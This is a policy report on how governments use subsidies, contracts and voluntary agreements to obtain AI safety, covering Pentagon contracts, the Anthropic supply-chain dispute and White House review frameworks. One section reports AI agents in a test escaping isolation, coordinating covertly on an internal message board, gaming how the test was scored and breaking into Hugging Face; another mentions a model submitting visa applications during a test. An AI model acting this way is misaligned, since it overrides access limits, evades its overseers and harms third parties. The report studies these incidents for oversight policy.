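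Some governments already subsidise computing power. Beijing's city government provides 100 million RMB a year to firms that offer services based on large AI models, and pays up to 30% of their computing costs. Shenzhen's scheme is larger, at 500 million RMB a year and up to 50% of costs. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) use Beijing's scheme as an example when they ask whether such subsidies are worth the money.

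In one economic model, two firms pay a provider to train its AI model further on the firms' specialised data. A subsidy lowers the provider's costs, so it charges less for this training. The firms then use more data and sell better products. Consumers always gain, but their gain exceeds the cost of the subsidy only if computing and data preparation are both fairly cheap. If preparing data is expensive, for instance because lawyers must check thousands of legal questions, the firms don't use much more data even when computing gets cheaper.

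As the subsidy rate rises, the net benefit first grows, then shrinks, and can become a loss when firms train far more than consumers would pay for. Since computing tends to become cheaper, a subsidy that is wasteful today may be worthwhile later.

Qian and colleagues measure what consumers gain. They treat quality as a single number that rises with the amount of data, so their model does not distinguish a more capable product from a safer one. Beijing's subsidy may be good value for consumers and still increase danger in the way Jensen and colleagues describe.

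### Rewards and punishments in an AI race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments. In its model, developers race for a large prize and can be careful or careless. Careless developers work faster but risk a disaster that destroys their winnings. Over time, developers copy whichever approach has earned the most.

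If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers become careful without outside pressure when the chance of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, they do better on average if they are all careless, because the extra speed outweighs the occasional loss. Incentives are useful only between these values, where developers would all be better off careful but each is tempted to win by cutting corners.

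Careful developers can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or reward a careful one by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slows the developer that makes it. In the middle range, punishment usually reduces carelessness at least as well as reward does, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more.

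When the chance of disaster is low, strong punishment can suppress fast work that would have left the developers better off. Rewards do not have this drawback, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and punishments when it is clearly high.

The model's case for rewards depends on the assumption that only the careless developer suffers from a disaster. If the public suffers too, carelessness becomes unacceptable at a risk much lower than 33%, and a government has less reason to worry about punishing too much. The model's incentives come from rival developers and change how fast a developer works, so the results do not apply directly to a government that pays in money.

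The same line of research confirms that small penalties achieve little when the prize is large. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a chance that someone exposes a careless developer, which then loses its earnings for that round. Han and colleagues found that this risk did not change their results in a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than any one round's earnings. A developer that hopes to dominate an industry would care just as little about losing a contract. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends the model to developers that promise one another to be careful and punish those that break the promise. This again requires them to notice when someone breaks it.

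### Paying only for what officials can measure

A contract has to specify something that officials can check, and this can distort the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that many employers pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses, because most jobs involve several tasks. A bonus for the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others, and the employer may lose more than it gains. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing.

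Safety work has the same problem. Suppose a developer employs 100 safety researchers. Half run standard tests, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and half look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. If the government pays for each standard test, the developer may move 40 researchers from the open-ended search to the tests. Officials would see nearly twice as many tests, but the search that might have found the most serious problem would almost stop.

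In terms of the simple bargain, q is close to 1 for the tests and close to 0 for the search. If inspectors could detect a half-hearted search only one time in twenty, the benefit and the fine together would have to be worth twenty times what the developer saves by neglecting the search, which few contracts could offer.

The argument assumes that the two tasks compete for the same staff and that the developer would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. If standard tests often gave researchers ideas about where else to look, paying for tests could improve both the tests and the search for unknown dangers. And if the developer was not already searching for unknown dangers, paying for tests would not reduce that work.

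Where bonuses would lead a developer to neglect safety work that is hard to measure, a government could instead pay a flat sum for a safety team of a certain size and for access to its work, much as an employer pays a salary. It would then have to rely on the researchers' own motivation. It could also pay a separate organisation to do only the open-ended search for safety problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat job design as an alternative to bonuses because a worker who has only hard-to-measure tasks has no easily measured ones to favour.

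### Rewarding the appearance of danger

A payment can also change what a developer wants the government to believe about it. Jensen and colleagues found that when firms disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the less worried one. Its more worried rival will not cut safety much to compete, while the less worried firm can slow down once it has an advantage. This may be good policy if firms' attitudes never change, but a developer that knew of the policy would have a reason to seem less worried than it was.

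Suppose a developer expects a $1 billion investment in safety to return $1.1 billion through fewer accidents and more trust from customers. It would do the work without payment and gain $100 million. The government then offers $200 million to any developer that would otherwise skip the work. If the developer pretends it would skip the work, it can collect the payment and gain $300 million. A more careful company that had already done the work would receive nothing, and might delay its next precaution until someone offered to pay for it.

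The German socialists could tell voters that fear of them had brought reforms, but they also had to look practical. Developers likewise have to reassure customers, investors and staff, and looking dangerous could lose them more than a subsidy is worth. The incentive to look dangerous is therefore strongest when the payment is large and the developer can look dangerous to officials without the public finding out.

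The government could avoid rewarding reluctance by paying every developer that meets a fixed standard, including those that would have met it anyway. This would cost more. For example, if one of three developers needs no persuading, paying all three equally costs 50% more than paying only the other two. Penalizing developers that miss the standard would cost the government less and discourage them from looking dangerous, but it would also give them a reason to hide accidents. To keep developers reporting accidents, the government could pay for prompt and complete incident reports, whether the news was good or bad.

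## Government contracts with AI developers

The United States government already buys from the leading AI developers and can attach conditions to its purchases. Its contracts are the closest real test of whether public money can obtain safety cooperation. So far, agencies have used these contracts mainly to get useful tools, protect their own data and loosen developers' limits on military use.

### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

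On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO 2025). The Pentagon can spend up to $200 million under each award, but it may spend much less. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

The announcement gave few details of the terms. The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes four agreements to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

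The Pentagon was buying expertise as well as software. All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, and the Pentagon expected the companies to influence how it used their technology. The Tennessee Valley Authority similarly relied on experts from the agricultural colleges, who changed its aims.

One item in the contracts resembles safety work. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". The AI Now Institute, a research group, reprinted this passage with criticism from its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, and argued that a developer has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own products. She preferred independent assessments.

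The forecasts could still be useful, because developers know more than officials about what their next models will do. But a forecast does not oblige a company to change anything, and officials would find it hard to tell whether the company was being frank or just trying to reassure them.

Government work has also brought some testing and security checks. Before the Pentagon puts a new Claude model into use, it and outside cloud providers test the model's security and performance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic answers questions but does not supervise these tests. The company also went through 18 months of vetting to obtain clearance for top-secret work. Anthropic accepted these precautions in order to sell to the government, but they protect the customer. The tests take place before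 military use, which may come after the public release, and a model that passes them can still be dangerous when someone else uses it.

Another term may have had the opposite effect. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended OpenAI contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse some requests as a safety measure, although a military user may have good reasons to request things that the public should not get. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract did not contain it.

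The released records do not settle whether the version with the clause was the signed contract or, as OpenAI says, a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Even if it was a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted to buy.

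### A clause about data

Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use. The GSA's new AI clause came into force on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause binds companies that sell the government a chatbot, agent or other product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It does not apply to a contractor that uses a language model only in its own internal systems.

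Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model. The rules therefore still apply when a reseller offers an agency a chatbot built on another company's model. The clause takes precedence over a company's own terms of service.

Its main purpose is to protect government data. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the June 2026 draft defined this data as everything the government submits to a model and everything the model produces for the government under the contract. According to PubKGroup, a government contracting news service, that draft gave the government ownership of the data and prohibited companies from using it to train models or for other commercial purposes. The final version narrowed the definition of outputs to exclude some technical information. It also added a definition for records that reveal how the government works,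 such as query patterns that could show an agency's priorities.

A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the government's contracting officer within 72 hours. If an employee copied an agency's confidential documents into a training set, for example, the company would probably have three days to report it. As Wiley describes the duty, it would not apply if the company's model escaped from a test environment and broke into a hospital's computers, unless the incident also broke one of the clause's rules, for instance by exposing government data.

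Wiley's summary lists no duty to test models for catastrophic risks, let outsiders audit the developer or delay a dangerous model. GSA's clause still shows how a government could impose such duties, because it applies to developers through their resellers, overrides their standard terms and sets a deadline for reporting. GSA could in principle add a similar deadline for reporting serious safety incidents.

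Companies would probably resist. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft by the August deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) found that many objected to the draft's breadth. Palantir, which builds data software for the government, argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and urged it to withdraw the clause. Nvidia warned that developers who publish their models for anyone to download could not meet the requirements, since they might have no relationship with the government. Some companies said they might have to sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts.

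GSA went ahead anyway, but it does not require contractors to pass on its rules about the origin and foreign control of open models, which partly answers Nvidia's objection. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking. Since companies fought hard over data protection, they would presumably fight harder over a precaution that delayed their products.

In its June draft, GSA tried to use procurement to influence how models behave by including "unbiased AI principles", which addressed bias rather than catastrophe. A contractors' group replied that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

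### Discounts for the government

AI developers have been giving agencies discounts, whereas one would expect agencies to pay generously if they were using purchases to win favours from developers. On 27 October 2026 GSA announced that agencies would get 40% off the price of Claude, with no minimum purchase. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that Anthropic had previously charged agencies $1 per user, and that Google was offering Gemini models for 47 cents per agency until mid-November.

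An agency with 20,000 users would have paid $20,000 under Anthropic's old offer, so the company can hardly have made it for the revenue. The developers more likely wanted officials to get used to their products, or hoped that a government customer would reassure private ones. In its case against the Pentagon, Anthropic said it had also committed substantial resources to securing critical software with its Mythos model, at no cost to national security customers.

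This evidence suggests that the companies are courting the government. That could strengthen officials' bargaining position, because a company willing to give up revenue to win government business might also accept a safety condition. But that advantage can shrink once agencies depend on the product. Wilkinson describes agencies struggling with their dependence on promotional prices as the first offers expired. Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced those offers with usage-based charges, which are hard to predict because a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

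The discounts also make payment a weaker inducement. A company that earns almost nothing from a contract loses little income when the government cancels it. Officials would instead have to threaten whatever else the company wanted from the relationship, such as a better reputation or a chance of later sales.

### How small the contracts are

Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Their Pentagon awards each ran for two years. If the Pentagon spent up to the ceiling on both, it would pay the two companies a combined $200 million a year, or 0.2% of that revenue.

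The comparison is a little unfair to the Pentagon. It made the awards a year before the date of Todd's figure, when they were a larger part of the companies' income. The awards also led to more work on classified networks. But $200 million a year is a maximum, and the companies' profit on it would be smaller still.

Contracts of this size could pay for tests and reports, but they could hardly pay a developer to hold back in a race. If a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual sales delayed a new model for a month at the Pentagon's request, and that month's sales fell by only 5%, it would lose about $208 million. That is more than twice the $100 million a year that one award can pay. The award could cover a team of 50 people to test models and report to the government, which would cost $50 million at $1 million each.

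A government can take away far more than it pays, however. When the Pentagon tried to end both its own purchases from Anthropic and its contractors' business with the company, Anthropic estimated that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most its award could pay in a year. Anthropic had reason to stress its losses in court, but the government did not rebut the figure. However, the Pentagon used this threat to try to remove safety limits.

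### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or stop the Pentagon from breaking the rules.

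In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

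Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

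Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". His judgement is not neutral, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just gained from his company's refusal. Hegseth had been right that he could find other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks for any "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026),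 a critic of the agreements, cited a press report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give way.

Competition among developers made it easy for the Pentagon to reject a restriction. The same competition could have helped the Pentagon get more safety if it had wanted it, because a company that refused an audit could have lost the contract to one that accepted it.

### Two designations and two courts

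Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March, and the company received notice the next day. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, challenges to the designation went to a different court under each law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
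| First decision | 26 March: blocked the designation during the case | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also ruled against the president's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but said this did not entitle it to impose such broad penalties.

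The appeals court gave more weight to military judgement from the start. Its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the court weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

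The two designations rest on different laws, so one can be lawful while the other is not. But the rulings still conflict over the Constitution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority in Washington as saying that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the supply-chain law "or the Constitution".

As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems while civilian agencies keep using it. The ban is also narrower than Hegseth first announced. Government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, another Wiley publication.

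On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

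### The arguments on each side

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should make military decisions, because they answer for them and a supplier does not. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for a contractor's permission during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

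Amodei replied that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. The phone call was Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions to that policy, so the dispute was about the limits themselves.

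Anthropic's case for the limits depends on whether the law already imposes them. Warren argues that it does not. The Pentagon buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, and no law forbids it to use lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore have allowed much of what worried Amodei. Someone who trusts Congress to close such gaps will still object to a company closing them by contract. Anthropic's limits would also have applied only to its own models.

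The government also said that Claude itself was a danger. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war, and called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The evidence for this was weak. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over. In the California case, the government did not dispute this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

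The government's fallback argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which could secretly train its moral views into a model before delivery. This worry is more serious, because no one can yet examine a model closely enough to rule it out. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every developer's models have this problem, and the Pentagon responded by buying technology from eight other companies.

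The government's own conduct also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company. Her explanation fits these facts better than a fear of sabotage does, though the Pentagon may also have believed that a supplier should not set the terms of war.

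The dispute could discourage other developers from telling the government about the limits of their models. Amodei warned that Claude was not ready for a certain use, which a buyer interested in safety would want to know, and Anthropic lost business after standing by the warning. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work at major AI companies warned of a chill on professional debate. Both groups were supporting Anthropic, and nobody has measured whether developers have become more guarded. OpenAI says it refused the "minimal refusal rates" clause, which suggests that a company can still reject contract terms in private.

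### California's different choice

In June 2026, while the Pentagon defended its ban in court, California made an agreement with Anthropic for its own government. Chakraborty (2026), in *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*, presents the partnership as part of Governor Gavin Newsom's effort to make the state the country's testing ground for AI in government.

The contrast shows how hard it is for one public buyer to discipline a developer that has other willing buyers. Those buyers protected Anthropic from the full effect of the federal ban, but they would equally protect a careless company. If the federal government refused to buy from a developer that skipped safety tests, a state or thousands of private firms could still sign with it. A safety condition would have more force if several large buyers adopted it together.

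California also had a political motive, since Newsom, a Democrat and prominent opponent of Trump, could gain by backing a company the president had attacked. If developers see political quarrels influence who gets public contracts, they may conclude that good relations with whoever is in office matter more than good conduct.

### What purchasing power has been used for

In the contract terms that have become public, agencies ask for what customers usually want, such as better tools, confidentiality, low prices and freedom to use a product as they choose. The security vetting and the risk forecasts come closest to safety cooperation. None of the known terms requires a developer to submit to an outside audit of the whole company, report dangerous incidents that occur outside government work or delay a model. The White House sought promises about audits through the voluntary Joint Commitment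 rather than a contract.

Agencies have hardly tried to buy safety through contracts, so this episode does not show that it can't be done. The Pentagon demanded fewer limits from Anthropic and threatened the company when it declined, but did not offer more money for better tests. The episode is evidence of what officials wanted from developers and of the damage a large buyer can threaten, but it is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a fair price for a precaution.

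Even these conclusions are provisional, because the government blacked out much of the text it released to The Intercept. By September it had produced a contract for work on classified networks for only one of the companies in the lawsuit, OpenAI. Warren complained that Congress had not received the details either. In July she asked the Pentagon whether all eight companies had signed the same terms, what safeguards those terms contained, and whether any company had received narrower language that Anthropic had not been offered.

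The missing text could include safety conditions or more clauses like the one about refusals. Some of it may have to remain secret to protect military plans, but secrecy also makes a safety condition less effective. If a developer agreed in a classified contract to hold back a dangerous model, it might do so, but its competitors would not know and so would have no reason to slow down too.

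## Voluntary safety agreements and whether companies keep them

American agencies have hardly tried to buy safety through contracts, but the White House has asked AI developers for it without offering to pay. Between June and December 2026, the leading developers agreed to let officials examine new models before release and to hire outside auditors. Developers had made similar promises in 2023 and kept some of them.

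### Thirty days before release

The process began with an executive order that Trump nearly signed in a stricter form. On 21 May he cancelled the signing ceremony after technology executives had already assembled at the White House, according to *New AI Executive Order*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Trump said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

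The cancelled draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had secured the shorter period and kept the reviews voluntary when others wanted them compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks may have pushed for a shorter review than the companies needed, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some in the industry had expected a longer one.

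The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

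Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for new models, so officials who found a danger could warn the company but could not use the order to stop the release.

Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, and avoids giving criminals ideas. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether the order covers their model, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. The tests also concern only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

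The length of the review matters because developers are racing each other. On the invented figures used earlier with Gan's model, a developer that waits a month while two rivals carry on loses about $1.6 billion in expected winnings. If it waited three months while they carried on, it would lose nearly $5 billion. If all three waited three months, each would lose about $250 million. A voluntary review costs each developer much less if everyone takes part, but each has a reason to skip it if it thinks the others will skip it too.

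Companies also had reasons to take part that are not in the order. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer that declined a review could face criticism if its model later proved harmful, and Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary terms can become a standard that everyone has to meet. The government had also shown that it could interfere with releases. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, fearing that foreign adversaries would use it for attacks, and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A developer that voluntarily submits a model after that may be trying to avoid harsher intervention.

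### The unpublished testing framework

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public knows about it from press reports and from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

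By these accounts, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are expected to submit a model when it is almost ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration then review it for up to 30 days.

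Officials learn more about what customers will use by testing a nearly finished model. But by then the developer has paid for the training and probably planned the launch, so a serious change would be expensive. An earlier test would give officials more influence over the final model. It would also catch dangers that arise while the company is still using the model privately.

The framework may also limit a developer's private use of its model. During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have only limited access. This could be the most burdensome term for a developer whose researchers rely on its newest model, because the company would lose research time as well as sales. It is also one of the least certain, because it comes from a press report about a document that outsiders can't read.

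Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Smaller companies that publish their weights would avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models the government has reviewed. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though those companies would be unlikely to submit their models to an American intelligence agency in any case.

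Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". It repeated its demand for publication in a 9 September letter to Trump, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Hashim, Irwin and Ford are far more sympathetic to regulation, but in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) they likewise say that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

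If they are right, the reviews are voluntary mainly in name, and the developers' agreement is weak evidence of what companies will do by choice. The export controls on Fable support this view. However, the government has to find a separate legal power each time it wants to delay a model, and a licensing authority would not.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A review before release would have come too late to prevent the year's best-known accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the attack back to early May. According to Nolan's summary of their talk at a security conference, agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared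 partly working attacks and divided up the work.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

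Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the attack, and that executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. This problem is common when a government relies on a company's own controls, because the people who want to move quickly often outrank those who want to check.

### What the six companies signed

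The Joint Commitment of 29 September, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, addresses this kind of accident. The companies first promise to use internal controls to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which includes making sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. They also promise to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, which are meant to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Mascellino adds that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards.

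Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI among the six signers, because xAI is now part of SpaceX and Elon Musk signed for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign.

One of the signers largely wrote the terms. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought of the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and he and administration officials helped shape the wording. The government therefore did not have to press the industry for these promises. But a company that drafts its own obligations is unlikely to include one it would hate to carry out, and none of the four promises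 requires a developer to delay a model.

Some of the promised steps were ones the companies already took or had already committed to, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord says "it may make sense to codify" the steps in law over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

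The accord set no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would handle misuse of AI. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency acts against deceptive business practices, so it would be the most natural one to pursue a company that broke a public promise.

### Deadlines and a task force

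Trump created a body to follow up the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its first action, in October, was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the instruction. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reporting was not among the four promises the companies had signed two weeks earlier.

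On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
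| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check its compliance | January 2027 |

The dates make the agreement easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's reporter, who thought the meeting added "heft" to the accord. But the deadlines are mostly for setting up teams and plans, so a company could meet every one with a lenient auditor and a low internal standard. The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish, and the five commitments do not include publishing an auditor's findings or holding back a model that fails.

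### How earlier promises fared

The 2023 White House commitments are the best guide to how companies treat such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score each company against a list of criteria for whether it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six scores, all at least 60%, belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

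These scores are better than a cynic would expect from promises without penalties. The companies that build the most capable models, whose cooperation a government most needs, scored best. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies, so it had less time to comply and perhaps less to report. Microsoft and Amazon were among the top six but did not sign the Joint Commitment, so a refusal to sign is not good evidence that a company is careless.

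The scores do not show how much safety the promises produced, because a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score low, and good communications could raise a company's score. The study found that, two years later, public information still left it highly uncertain what companies had done to fulfil their promises. It attributed this to vague wording and the White House's failure to set up any way of monitoring the results.

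A harder problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. Suppose a developer was already testing its models for dangerous abilities in June 2023 and promised in July to do so. It would get full marks for testing, but the government would have gained only a public statement. To measure the promise's effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and did not sign, or one company's conduct before and after signing. The before-and-after comparison would also be difficult, because AI models and public concern about them both grew quickly.

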